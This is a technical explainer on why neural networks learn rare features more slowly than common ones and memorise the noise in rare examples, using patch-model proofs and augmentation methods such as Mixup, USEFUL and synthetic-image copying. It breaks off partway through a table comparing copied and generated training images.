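# How neural networks learn common and rare features at different rates, and why the rare ones decide how well they generalise

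## Features, frequency and strength: what the reader needs first

A neural network learns some patterns in its data sooner than others, and how often a pattern occurs strongly affects the order. For example, a network might be trained to tell whether a photograph contains a cow, using photographs in which most of the cows face right and a few face left. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) uses this case to explain what can go wrong. The network learns to detect right-facing cows, which is enough to classify nearly all the cow photographs correctly. It can get the rest right without learning what left-facing cows look like, because each photograph has accidental details, such as a fence post or an odd cloud, that distinguish it from the others. The network then gets a perfect score on the training photographs but can't recognise a left-facing cow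 in a new photograph that lacks those details.

The choice of which direction is common is arbitrary. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) made it left, and added brown and black cows, and cows seen from the front and from the side. These added cases are harder to repair, because flipping an image makes a right-facing cow face left, but no flip or rotation makes a brown cow black.

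### The terms, and how training works

A *feature* is a pattern in the input that helps predict the label, which is the right answer ("cow" or "no cow"). Its *frequency* is the fraction of training examples that contain it, and its *strength* is how large it is in those examples. *Noise* is anything in an example that is unrelated to the label and will not recur in new examples. *Memorisation* means fitting a training example by using its noise, such as a fence post in one cow photo. A network *generalises* if it also does well on new examples from the same source, and memorised noise does not help it do so.

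Training needs a measure of error. The label y is +1 if the photograph x shows a cow and −1 if it doesn't. The network outputs a number F(x), which is positive if its verdict is "cow". The product z = y·F(x) is positive when the network is right, and large when it is right by a wide margin. Most of the proofs in this field measure error with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), or a similar loss for more than two classes. The logistic loss is 0.69 at z = 0, where the network is undecided, and less than 0.01 at z = 5.

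Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it calculates how the loss would change if each weight (each adjustable number in the network) moved a little, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the step averages over all the examples, a pattern in a thousand photographs gets a hundred times as many contributions as a pattern in ten. The size of each contribution depends on the derivative of that example's loss, which has magnitude 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the margin by which the network gets the example right. This is one half for an undecided example (z = 0) and under one hundredth at z = 5. An example that the network already gets right by a good margin therefore almost stops influencing the weights, whether the network relied on a feature or on an incidental detail such as a fence post.

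### The patch model

Photographs are too messy for proofs, so theorists use artificial data instead. In the patch model, each example consists of P patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. In Shen and colleagues' version, one patch holds a feature, which is a unit vector v_k multiplied by the label y, so its sign gives the class. The feature is drawn at random from K possible features, and the probability ρ_k of drawing the k-th is that feature's frequency. Another patch holds strong Gaussian noise, which consists of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The remaining patches can hold *feature noise*, a faint copy of some feature with the sign of the wrong class.

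Zou and colleagues simplify this to one common and one rare feature per class and fill the remaining patches with Gaussian noise. All four features have length one, so the rare ones are exactly as strong as the common ones. The other quantities depend on n, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, and leaving out constants, about ten would carry a rare feature, and each noise patch would be about ten times as long as any feature. The proof also requires d, the number of values in each patch, to grow faster than n^6. For 10,000 examples that means more than 10^24 values per patch, which no real image has. Shen and colleagues require only that d be much larger than n², and expect that d much larger than n would be enough.

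The dimension is high so that independent random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to any fixed feature. Each training example's noise vector therefore points in a direction that no other example shares, and it represents the fence post mathematically.

The network in these proofs is a small convolutional one with two layers, of which only the first learns:

F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p ψ(w_c · x_p)

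Each filter w_c is a vector of d weights. The network takes the inner product of every filter with every patch (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), applies a function ψ to each inner product, and sums the results. Since the network applies every filter to every patch, the feature's position in the image does not matter. The function ψ behaves like a power function for small values and, in most versions, like a straight line for large ones. Zou and colleagues use the square.

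The fourth power suppresses feature noise. Suppose an example has 10,000 patches, each with a trace of a wrong feature at strength 0.001. In a linear network, the traces would add up to 10 and obscure a real feature of strength 1. With a fourth power, ignoring constants, they add up to only 0.00000001.

### Why an inner product measures learning

The proofs describe how w · v, the inner product of a filter w with a feature v, changes during training. A filter applied to a patch containing y·v produces y times w · v. If w · v is close to zero, the feature has almost no effect on the output. Once w · v reaches about 1 for some filter, the feature alone is enough to push the output clearly towards the right label. The weights start as small random numbers, so w · v is initially tiny for every feature, common or rare.

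Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training patches to each filter. At any moment, a filter is therefore its random starting point plus some amount of each feature and some amount of each example's noise. These components are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product w · v measures how much of the feature v the filter w has learned, and the inner product of w with an example's noise vector measures how far the network has memorised that example. This decomposition is still standard. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) uses it, and *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) simplifies the data to two patches, one with the signal and one with noise.

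Shen and colleagues describe two extreme solutions. One is a filter made of the sum of all the features, which classifies both the training data and new data correctly. The other is a filter made of the sum of all the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label. It classifies the training data almost perfectly but is useless on new data. Neither the training loss nor the size of the network rules out the second filter. Gradient descent finds a mixture of the two, and the composition of that mixture depends on which inner products grow first.

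### Where the model comes from

The setting comes from research on ensembles. An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks, say ten, that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. It is more accurate than any of its members, even though each member already fits the training data perfectly and all of them score about the same on new data. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explained this gain by the structure of the data, which they call *multi-view*. For example, a network can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

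Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. Both features appear in 80% of a class's examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every example also contains a feature from the other class at a tenth of full strength. Its random start determines which feature of each class a network quickly learns, and that one feature is enough to get 90% of the training examples right. Those examples then stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorises them and finishes with 100% accuracy in training and 90% on new data.

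The missed feature appears in 90% of its class, as often as the one the network learned, but few examples need it. Once the network can classify most of the data using the first feature, it has to learn the second from the remaining tenth. Shen and colleagues later gave the features unequal frequencies from the outset, so that the network regularly misses the rarer feature and the outcome no longer depends on the random initialisation.

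The theorems apply to data with many classes, where a small share μ of examples nearly lack one of the two features. They also cover *distillation*, which trains a new network to match the ensemble's graded outputs ("mostly car, a little cat") as well as the labels, and *self-distillation*, which trains one network to match another of the same kind. The table lists the proved error rates beside the accuracies that Allen-Zhu and Li measured with ResNet-28-2, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

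| Training | Proved error on new data | Measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 76.38% |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ | 81.13% |
| Distillation from the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | 79.03% |
| Self-distillation | at most 0.26μ | 78.12% |

In the theory, distillation works because a picture of one class can contain faint traces of another class's features. An ensemble that has all the features responds to a trace of cat in a car picture, whichever cat feature it is, so a network trained to reproduce that response must learn both cat features. The measured order of the four methods fits the theory, but the sizes of the gains fit less well. Distillation recovers a little over half of the ensemble's gain, where the theorem predicts nearly all of it, and the ensemble removes only about a fifth of the single network's errors. Either the ensemble's ten networks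 together still miss many of the features, or most of the errors on CIFAR-100 have some other cause.

Other experiments test the mechanism more directly. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten networks as one large network, its accuracy was 73.18%, lower than that of a single network, so the ensemble's gain does not come from its size. On artificial data without separate views, ensembles brought essentially no improvement. Heat maps of ten networks on car pictures showed that different networks responded to different parts of the car. In the most telling test, each of eight new networks received only an eighth of the channels in a trained network's intermediate output. In one configuration, the accuracy of the single networks fell from 78.53% to 74.93%, while that of their ensemble fell only from 81.84% to 81.74%. The information needed to classify an image therefore seems to be present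 in several places at once.

Real images may not divide into views in the way the theory assumes. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. They took the main directions of variation in each network's last layer as its features, matched them across networks, and counted which images contained which. The ensemble was most confident about images with few features, while difficult images had many, often uncommon ones. This is the reverse of what the multi-view account predicts. They also found that the more images contained a feature, the more of the 20 networks had learned it. This is a correlation, and the method can only find features that at least one network learned, so the count may miss the rarest. But this link between frequency and learning is what matters for rare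 features, and it does not depend on the multi-view account being right in detail.

### Rare, weak and complex features

Features that networks learn late can be rare, weak or complex, three different properties that people often group together as "hard". A left-facing cow that fills the frame is *rare* because few training photographs show one, but it is very clear in those that do. A cow in fog is *weak* because it is faint, even if every photograph shows one. A *complex* feature takes many steps of computation to extract, however often and clearly it appears.

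Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the effects of complexity and rarity separately in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their networks received 32 binary inputs and had to report several features at once. An easy feature was the value of a single input, and a hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much more slowly, though both were equally common. A second experiment used two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half the data and the other in a tenth. When two features were equally difficult, the rarer one accounted for less of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues' explanation is that frequent features get more gradient updates and so are learned earlier.

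The networks still learned all four features perfectly, because there was so much data that even a tenth of it was enough. Rarity alone only slows learning. A network misses a rare feature altogether only if something else fits the examples first.

These properties are hard to separate in natural images. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and scored each for complexity by how early in the network's layers a linear readout could recover it. Simple features, such as detectors for the colours of grass and sky, dominated early in training, while complex ones, such as detectors for ears and other structured parts, emerged gradually. But grass and sky are also very common, so frequency may explain part of their head start. Complexity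 also depends on the network. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which uses patch data with easy and hard signals, a signal's difficulty depends on the architecture learning it.

In the patch model, features differ only in frequency and strength, not in complexity, because each is a single direction that one filter can pick up. *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*, a set of lecture slides by Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, gives a formula for the growth of w · v in which frequency and strength are multiplied together. A rare feature can therefore be learned as fast as a common one if it is strong enough. The same trade-off applies to the noise in a single photograph, which has the lowest possible frequency, one in n, but may be many times stronger than any cow feature. Whether the network learns left-facing cows or memorises the photographs of them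 depends on which reaches 1 first, the filter's inner product with the feature or with the noise.

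## Standard training when one example in ten has a rare feature

In the model that Zou and colleagues analysed, the network memorises the noise in the few photographs of left-facing cows long before it learns what a left-facing cow looks like. Standard training is gradient descent on the average loss over the original examples. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that it leaves an error on new data of at least ρ/2.01, where ρ is the fraction of examples with a rare feature. With one such example in ten, this minimum is about 5%, and nearly all the errors fall on examples with a rare feature. They also prove that Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples, removes almost all of this error.

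### The data and the network

In this version of the patch model, each class has its own features. Suppose the task is to tell cows from horses. Cows have a common feature v (facing right) and a rare feature v′ (facing left), and horses have a corresponding common feature u and rare feature u′. Each example is a cow or a horse with equal probability. One patch contains the common feature of that class with probability 1 − ρ, or the rare one with probability ρ. A few other patches contain feature noise, which is always a common feature, v or u, shrunk by a factor α. The choice between v and u doesn't depend on the class, so a photograph of a cow may contain a faint trace of a right-facing horse. The remaining patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, with any component along the four features removed.

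Zou and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial data with 300 training examples. Each example had five patches of 2,000 numbers, and the settings were ρ = 0.1, σ = 0.15 and α = 0.05. On average, 150 of the examples are cows, with 135 facing right and 15 facing left. The squared length of a noise patch is about 2,000 × 0.15² = 45, so the noise is about 6.7 times as long as a feature.

Because the network squares its inner products, a single sum could never count against "cow". The network therefore has two sets of filters, ten per class in the experiment, and two outputs:

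F_cow(x) = Σ_r Σ_p (w_r · x_p)²

and F_horse(x), which has the same form with its own filters. The larger output decides the verdict. For training, the network's probability of "cow" is e^(F_cow) / (e^(F_cow) + e^(F_horse)). Both outputs start close to zero, so every photograph begins with a probability of about one half.

### Three growth rates

Take one filter w from the cow set. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes it to

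w + (2η/n) Σ_i ℓ_i Σ_p (w · x_ip) x_ip

where x_ip is patch p of example i. The factor 2(w · x_ip) is the derivative of the square. The number ℓ_i is the size of that example's loss derivative, which again falls from 0.5 towards 0 as the network becomes confident, with a minus sign for horse photographs.

To see how fast the filter learns right-facing cows, take the inner product of this formula with v. The features and the noise are perpendicular to v, so only patches that contain v contribute. Each of the 135 right-facing cows adds ℓ_i (w · v), because v has length one. The feature noise adds less than one more example's worth, since its strength enters squared. With every ℓ_i at 0.5, one step multiplies w · v by

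1 + (2η/300) × 135 × 0.5 = 1 + 0.45η.

The calculation for left-facing cows is identical, except that only 15 photographs contribute, so one step multiplies w · v′ by 1 + 0.05η.

Each photograph's noise vector ξ gets a contribution only from that photograph, but the vector's length affects the contribution twice. A longer vector makes the filter respond more strongly, and gradient descent then adds that longer vector to the filter. The photograph therefore contributes 45 times as much as one with a feature of length one, and w · ξ grows by a factor of 1 + (2η/300) × 45 × 0.5 = 1 + 0.15η.

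A cow photograph updates a horse filter with the opposite sign. This shrinks the filter's inner products with v, v′ and the noise in cow photographs, so each set of filters specialises in its own class.

These rates imply that a feature of length one outgrows the noise only if the number of training examples in its class that contain it exceeds the squared length of the noise. The squared length here is 45, so the common feature, which appears in 135 examples, outgrows the noise, while the rare one, which appears in 15, does not. For a feature of length s, the number of examples is multiplied by s², so the feature for left-facing cows would grow as fast as the noise if it were √3, or about 1.7, times as strong.

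This rule depends on the number of examples, not their share of the training set. With the same noise and still one rare example in ten, tripling the training set to 900 examples would give 45 left-facing cows and a tie. The proof rules this out by making the noise longer and the rare feature rarer as the training set grows. Ignoring constant factors, the number of rare examples is the fourth root of n, the training set size, and the squared noise length is the square root of n. With 10,000 training examples, that gives 10 rare examples and a squared noise length of 100.

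### How many steps each takes

Growth by a fixed percentage per step is exponential, so the time to reach order one depends on the rate and on the logarithm of the starting value. In the experiment, the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the step size is 0.05. A filter's inner product starts at around 0.01 with any feature and 0.067 with a noise vector.

| | Common feature | Rare feature | One photograph's noise |
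|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples of the class that contain it | 135 | 15 | 1 |
| Squared length | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Growth per step | 0.45η | 0.05η | 0.15η |
| Starting inner product | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.067 |
| Steps to reach 1 | about 200 | about 1,800 | about 360 |

A feature that occurs in 45 cow photographs grows as fast as the noise but reaches 1 later, because the noise has a head start. To reach 1 at the same time as the noise, the feature would have to occur in about 77 cow photographs.

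These times are rough because the calculation holds ℓ_i at 0.5 until the end, although ℓ_i falls as soon as the network begins to fit an example. The calculation also follows a single typical filter, while the real network adds up ten, so its output reaches 1 when a typical inner product is only about 0.3.

The largest omission is the overlap between noise vectors. With 2,000 numbers per patch, two noise vectors are not quite perpendicular, and their inner product is typically about 1, compared with 45 for a noise vector with itself. But the training set contains about 600 noise patches, and with random signs their effects add up to about 25. The noise in one photograph may therefore grow considerably faster or slower than the table shows. The order of the three is more reliable than the numbers.

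### The three phases of the proof

The proof tracks the same inner products through three phases. In the first phase, which takes about 1/η steps up to logarithmic factors, the network learns the common features. Lemma 5.1 shows that w · v grows by a constant multiple of η per step, while the inner products with the rare features and with the noise stay close to their starting values. By the end of this phase, the network classifies the right-facing cows correctly, and their ℓ_i begin to fall.

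The left-facing cows still have ℓ_i near 0.5, so they now contribute most of the remaining gradient. For this second phase, Lemma 5.2 compares the rare feature with the noise in the photographs that contain it. The noise reaches order one after about n/(dσ²η) steps, when the network has barely learned the rare feature. Here dσ² is the squared noise length. (The paper's commentary on this lemma compares dσ² with ρ, but the proof compares it with ρn, the number of rare examples.) The separation is less clean in the worked example, where w · v′ grows from 0.01 to 0.025 by the time the noise reaches 1, after about 360 steps.

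The third phase lasts until the gradient has nearly vanished. Lemma 5.3 shows that the loss converges and that the network still classifies right-facing cows by their feature and each left-facing cow in the training set by its own noise.

### Why the rare feature never catches up

At a steady 0.05η per step, the network would learn the rare feature in 1,800 steps. Zou and colleagues ran their experiment for 20,000, yet standard training still learned the rare feature far less well than Mixup did. The rate holds only while the network is undecided about the left-facing cows. Only those 15 photographs contain v′, and memorising them removes the push on v′ along with the push on their noise.

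In the worked example, assume that ℓ is about the same for all 15 photographs at any given moment. A step then increases w · v′ by a fraction (2η/n) × 15ℓ, and w · ξ by a fraction (2η/n) × 45ℓ. The second fraction is three times the first however ℓ changes, so the rare feature's growth factor is always the cube root of the noise's. When the noise has grown 15-fold, from 0.067 to 1, the feature has grown only about 2.5-fold.

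Further training changes very little. By the time w · ξ reaches 3, this filter alone contributes 9 to the cow output, and ℓ has fallen to about 0.0001. The inner product with the rare feature, w · v′, is still below 0.04. For it to reach 1, w · ξ would have to grow to 67,000. But ℓ shrinks exponentially with the square of w · ξ, so no feasible number of steps would get it there. The proof sums ℓ over all the rare examples and all later steps, and likewise shows that the total is too small to change w · v′ by more than a constant factor.

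The common feature cannot help either, because it is perpendicular to v′. Gradient descent also stops strengthening it once the network classifies the right-facing cows correctly by a large enough margin.

### Why half of the new rare examples go wrong

On a new photograph of a left-facing cow, the memorised noise doesn't help and the rare feature has almost no effect on the output, so the feature noise determines the result. If the photograph contains a faint trace of a right-facing horse, the horse filters respond to it because they have learned u thoroughly. The cow filters respond to nothing of comparable size, so the network outputs "horse". If the trace comes from a right-facing cow, the network outputs "cow", which is correct only by chance. The two traces are equally likely, so the network misclassifies about half of the new left-facing cows. The bound has 2.01 instead of 2 to allow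 for unlikely events.

Even an extremely faint trace can determine which output is larger. In the proof, the trace's strength α is about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the trace is at one ten-thousandth of full strength and adds about 10⁻⁸ to the horse output, since the network squares it. The initial weights have a standard deviation below 1/√d, or 10⁻¹², so the rare feature adds less than about 10⁻²⁴ to either output.

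The same trace does no harm on the training photographs because the memorised noise outweighs it. The problem therefore doesn't show up in training accuracy.

With only 2,000 numbers per patch, the new photograph's own noise also matters. By the same rough arithmetic as before, it affects the network's answer about as much as the traces do, and both outweigh the rare feature. The answer for a left-facing cow would still be close to a coin toss, but now partly because of this noise. The experiment doesn't test this step, since Zou and colleagues reported how far the network had learned each feature, not how often it was wrong.

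### Which assumptions matter

The theorem does not cover the case of one rare example in ten, because its proof assumes that ρ, the fraction of rare examples, shrinks as the training set grows. With about ten rare examples in 10,000, the guaranteed error is only about 0.05%. The argument for larger fractions relies on the growth rates and the experiment.

The central argument barely depends on the requirement that d grow faster than n⁶, which looks like the least realistic assumption. The comparison between feature and noise needs noise vectors that barely overlap, which only requires d to be somewhat larger than n². The sixth power comes from the feature noise, because traces of strength 1/n have to stand out from the accidental overlaps between all the noise vectors. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, allow stronger traces and prove a similar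 failure with d as low as about n^2.5, which is still 10¹⁰ for 10,000 examples. The experiment had d = 2,000 and n² = 90,000, well outside the range of any of these proofs, and the network still failed to learn the rare feature.

The assumption that features are perpendicular is a more serious restriction. Suppose v′ and v have a small inner product c. A filter that has learned v then responds to a left-facing cow with strength c, without having learned anything from left-facing cows. This adds about c² to the cow output, compared with about 2α² = 0.005 from two patches with traces of a horse. An overlap of 0.07 would be enough to outweigh them. In the proof's scaling, any overlap clearly larger than 1/n would be enough.

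Left-facing and right-facing cows have much in common, so a real network would probably recognise many left-facing cows from what it learned about right-facing ones. The theorem is about the part of a rare example that common examples do not share. Overlap can also hurt, for instance if black cows are rare and look more like the horses in the training set than like the brown cows.

The threshold depends on the activation function. Shen and colleagues found that, for an activation function with power q, the network misses a feature if the number of examples containing it is well below the noise length raised to the power q. With the square, the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the inner product, so the noise's head start matters only a little. With higher powers, larger inner products grow by a larger percentage, so the head start compounds. For noise of length 6.7, the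 threshold is 45 examples with the square, about 300 with the cube and about 2,000 with the fourth power. In their model, both classes use the same feature with opposite signs, so all 270 common examples in a set of 300 would count together. With the fourth power, the network would memorise even those. A high power therefore makes the network more prone to memorise, although it also protects it against feature noise.

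At the other extreme, the smoothed leaky ReLU in Oh and Yun's network is close to a straight line on each side of zero, so the inner products grow at a roughly steady pace whatever their current size. The comparison is still between the number of examples and the squared noise length, so the rule does not depend on using a squared activation.

Shen and colleagues also looked at a simple linear predictor, which adds up all the training patches, each multiplied by its label. It has no stopping point, so fitting the examples with noise cannot stop it from learning a feature. Noise does harm only through chance overlap with the noise in new examples. The predictor picks up a feature if the feature's frequency exceeds roughly the squared noise length divided by √(nd). For the numbers above and one noise patch per example, this threshold is about 0.06, so the predictor would just pick up a feature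 with a frequency of 0.1. The comparison supports the vanishing-gradient explanation, although the predictor is artificial and linear models cannot handle feature noise in many patches.

The proofs cover only networks in which one layer learns, but Shen and colleagues found the same problem in deeper convolutional networks on artificial data, even when the rare kind of example was just a shifted version of the common kind. The proofs also assume that every training step uses all the examples, whereas in practice people train on small random batches. The push on each inner product is the same when averaged over many batches, so the growth rates should be similar for small steps, but none of the three papers proves this.

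Another assumption of the model is that noise never recurs. In real data, the incidental details of one photograph sometimes appear in another, and memorising them can then help.

The last restriction is training time. Theorem 4.1 as stated covers a number of steps equal to some power of log n, divided by η. For large n, this is fewer than the roughly √n/η steps that memorisation takes, and the theorem as stated does not cover what happens afterwards. Lemma 5.3 fills this gap because it holds for any number of steps up to a polynomial in n, and the argument about new examples relies only on the inner products that the lemma bounds. The earlier proof by Shen and colleagues stops when the network first classifies all the training data correctly. Oh and Yun later proved that the rare features remain unlearned for a number of steps polynomial in d, divided by η.

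## Adding examples of a rare feature: flips, copies, synthetic images and finer labels

In the worked example of the previous section, the network memorised the left-facing cows because only 15 photographs showed one, while the squared length of the noise was 45. The obvious remedy is to add more left-facing cows. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph takes almost no effort and turns the 135 right-facing and 15 left-facing cows into 150 of each. By the same rough arithmetic, a filter's inner product with the left-facing feature now reaches 1 after about 370 steps, while its inner product with one photograph's noise takes about 720.

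The second number assumes that mirroring also changes the noise. If the filters responded identically to a fence post and its mirror image, each photograph's noise would occur twice in the training set, and the network would memorise it after about 360 steps. So how well mirroring works depends on what it does to the incidental details as well as on the number of cows.

### Making every feature equally frequent

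Shen and colleagues proved that this kind of augmentation works in a more general setting, with K features of unequal frequency and one patch of strong noise per example. They apply K − 1 transformations to every training example. The kth transformation moves every feature k places along the list, returning to the start after feature K, so the first turns feature 1 into feature 2 and feature K into feature 1. The training set grows from n examples to nK, and each feature occurs in exactly n of them.

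Each transformation moves every one of the d numbers in a patch to a different position. A noise vector is almost perpendicular to its rearranged version, so the noise in the altered examples behaves like new noise. In the cow photographs, this is like the fence post changing beyond recognition while the cow only turns round.

The theorems mainly require two inequalities involving σ, the length of the noise, and q, the power in the activation function, which must be at least 3. First, the number of examples with any one rare feature must be well below σ^q, the threshold from the previous section, so that standard training memorises those examples. Second, σ^q must be well below n, so that the network learns every feature once each occurs in n examples. The theorems also require small starting weights, faint feature noise and a high dimension d.

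The paper gives one set of parameters that meets all the conditions, written as powers of d. For d = 10^12, these give about 9,100 training examples and five features. The common feature occurs in half of the examples and each of the other four in about 1,100. The noise is about 16 times as long as a feature. With q = 3, the cube of that ratio is about 4,000, which lies between 1,100 and 9,100 as required. So a feature can be too rare to learn even when more than a thousand examples contain it.

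By Theorem 3, when a network in standard training first classifies all the training data correctly by a clear margin, it has learned none of the rare features. Its error on new data is then at least about half of their combined frequency, which is close to a quarter in this example. (The exact factor is ½ minus a term that shrinks with the number of filters, and the proof allows only a few filters.) By Theorem 4, the error at the corresponding point in training with the augmentation is close to zero.

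The noise in a new example causes the errors here, whereas in Zou and colleagues' model, traces of common features decided the answer for a new left-facing cow. The filters still have their random starting weights along the rare feature, so they respond far more strongly to the noise vector, which is 16 times as long as the feature vector. As a result, the answer is again right only about half the time.

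### Why a linear classifier needs less help

On the same data, a linear classifier would hardly need the augmentation. Shen and colleagues worked out the linear classifier that separates the training examples by the widest margin, which gradient descent can find. The weight it gives to feature k is

1 / (1 + σ²/n_k)

where n_k is the number of training examples that contain the feature. In the example above, σ² is about 250 and n_k is about 1,100 for a rare feature, so the weight is about 0.8. A common feature gets about 0.95.

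This classifier also memorises noise, because every training example's noise vector enters it with some weight. But the noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise, so the memorised part has little effect on that example. Even a feature with only ten training examples, whose weight would be about 0.04, would have thousands of times more effect.

The network does so much worse because of the power in its activation function. As the previous section showed, a higher power raises the number of examples a feature needs to keep up with the noise, here from about 250 to about 4,000. The power also makes partial learning useless. An inner product of 0.04 with a feature, once cubed, adds less than 0.0001 to the output. A typical untrained filter's response to a new noise vector is more than a hundred times that.

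This qualifies the previous section's explanation, which relied on the vanishing gradient. A linear classifier's gradient also fades once the classifier fits the training data. That leaves some features with small weights, but in a linear classifier a small weight is enough.

Feature noise reverses the comparison. Faint traces of wrong-class features in thousands of patches add up in a linear classifier, as the first section explained, and Theorem 10 shows that no choice of weights avoids the problem. Take the feature with the smallest weight, and suppose first that this weight, w, is positive. An example with that feature gains w from it, but the traces subtract at least Λw, where Λ is their total strength. If Λ is above 1, the answer is wrong. If w is negative instead, the classifier gets examples wrong when Λ is below 1. Errors are therefore unavoidable if Λ is sometimes above 1 and sometimes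 below. (If Λ were always above 1, the classifier could simply read the label from the traces.)

The error that the theorem guarantees is very small because it is divided by P, the number of patches. The division is needed because the classifier in the theorem can use different weights at each position in the image. If it had to use the same weights everywhere, as a convolutional network does, the same argument would work without dividing by P. The non-linear network doesn't have this difficulty because its power function makes the traces negligible.

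### Tests with shifted rows and cropped images

Augmentation can also make an unwanted feature rarer. Many photographs of cows include grass, and a network may learn the grass instead of the cow. Shen and colleagues calculate, without a full proof, that a filter learns such a spurious feature at a rate proportional to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes.

They tested this on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They added a row of random pixel values to a fraction p of the images, placing it in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In one training set, the row stayed in the same place for each class. In another, it moved up or down by up to two pixels, at random in every epoch (one pass through the training data), while the rest of the image did not change. The test images had no added row.

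In one version the two rows were next to each other, so shifting mixed up their positions and the row no longer reliably indicated the class. Unsurprisingly, accuracy then stayed about the same for almost all values of p. In the other two versions, the rows were far enough apart that a shifted cat row never reached the dog rows, so the row remained as reliable a clue as before. Shifting it still improved accuracy on the test images. It replaced one position per class with five, each a fifth as frequent, which seems to have been enough to slow the network's learning of the clue. Ordinary random cropping, which also moves the animal, sometimes raised accuracy further.

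Shen and colleagues compared altered copies with new photographs by keeping the training set at 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and varying how many were independent photographs. With 30,000 photographs, for example, they made one altered copy of each of 20,000 of them to fill the remaining places. The copies stayed the same throughout training. The network did nearly as well as with 50,000 different photographs, as long as at least half of the images were independent. In their example, a copy that shifts a cat's ear by two pixels helps almost as much as a photograph of a new cat's ear.

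Shen and colleagues argue that one altered copy per photograph is too few to teach the network to ignore shifts, which is how augmentation is usually thought to work. They also cite Azulay and Weiss (2019), who found that networks trained with many shifted and rescaled images can still change their answer when an unfamiliar image moves by one pixel. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because 20,000 images, each paired with a shifted copy, might together teach the network a good deal about shifts. The experiment also did not measure which features the network learned.

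Adding examples of the wrong kind doesn't help. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with shifted features, mentioned in the previous section, each artificial example had 15 pixels, one of which held the feature. They started with a set in which the feature appeared equally often at each pixel, then added many more correctly labelled examples with the feature at pixel 3. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell, even though the network was convolutional and might have been expected to apply what it learned at one pixel to the others.

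### Copying the examples that the network learns late

Flipping a picture of a brown cow doesn't produce a black one, and people who train a network often don't know which of its features are rare. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) introduces USEFUL, a method that uses the network itself to choose which examples to copy. USEFUL trains the network for a few epochs, then sorts the examples of each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs. The cluster with the higher average loss holds most of the examples the network has not yet learned. USEFUL adds one copy of each example in that cluster and restarts training from the beginning.

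Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that makes a network learn features at more even speeds, inspired USEFUL. In the model behind USEFUL, every example contains a weak feature, and a fraction α also contain a stronger one. With a cubic activation function, gradient descent learns the stronger feature first if its strength times the cube root of α exceeds the strength of the weak feature. So the feature learned late in this model is weak but not rare, and the examples that need help are those without the strong feature.

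The supporting theorem is about making the weak feature stronger, which differs slightly from copying examples. With a cubic activation, two copies of an example push the weights along its feature as much as one example with the feature about 1.26 times as strong (the cube root of 2). The theorem also assumes that the noise is small, so it doesn't cover memorisation.

The method copies about 30% of the examples in CIFAR-10, half of those in CIFAR-100 and 60% of those in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It lowered the test error on every image dataset Nguyen and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the error of a ResNet-18 fell from 5.07% to 4.79%. Copying randomly chosen examples worked considerably less well, so longer training alone does not explain the gain. Copying the selected examples also worked better than doubling their weight in the loss.

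They also tested copying on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the birds appear against the background typical of their kind. Copying raised accuracy on a balanced test set by 5.8 percentage points without using any information about the backgrounds.

The CIFAR-10 images that USEFUL selects tend to show an object that is small, partly outside the frame or hard to make out. These images may contain a rare feature or just a faint common one, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. The distinction doesn't matter for copying, because a copy adds more of everything in the example, including its noise.

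### Copies repeat the noise

In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the copies with new images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Their method, TADA, selects examples the same way as USEFUL. The paper's Theorem 4.2 explains what goes wrong with copies.

Let k be the number of versions of each selected example in the enlarged training set, including the original, and let N be the size of that set. The theorem uses a cubic activation. If the versions are exact copies, one gradient step pushes a filter w along the noise ξ of a selected example by an amount proportional to

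(3k/N) · ℓ · (w · ξ)² · ‖ξ‖²

where ℓ is again the size of the loss derivative and ‖ξ‖ the length of the noise. If the other k − 1 versions are generated images that show the same feature with independent noise, the factor k disappears. The push along the feature is k times as large in both cases, because all k versions contain it.

The cow example has a squared activation instead of a cubic one, but the push on a feature or a noise vector is still proportional to the number of times it occurs, multiplied by its squared length. The table gives this product for the left-facing feature and for the noise in one photograph of a left-facing cow.

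| Training set | Left-facing feature | One photograph's noise |
|---|---|---|
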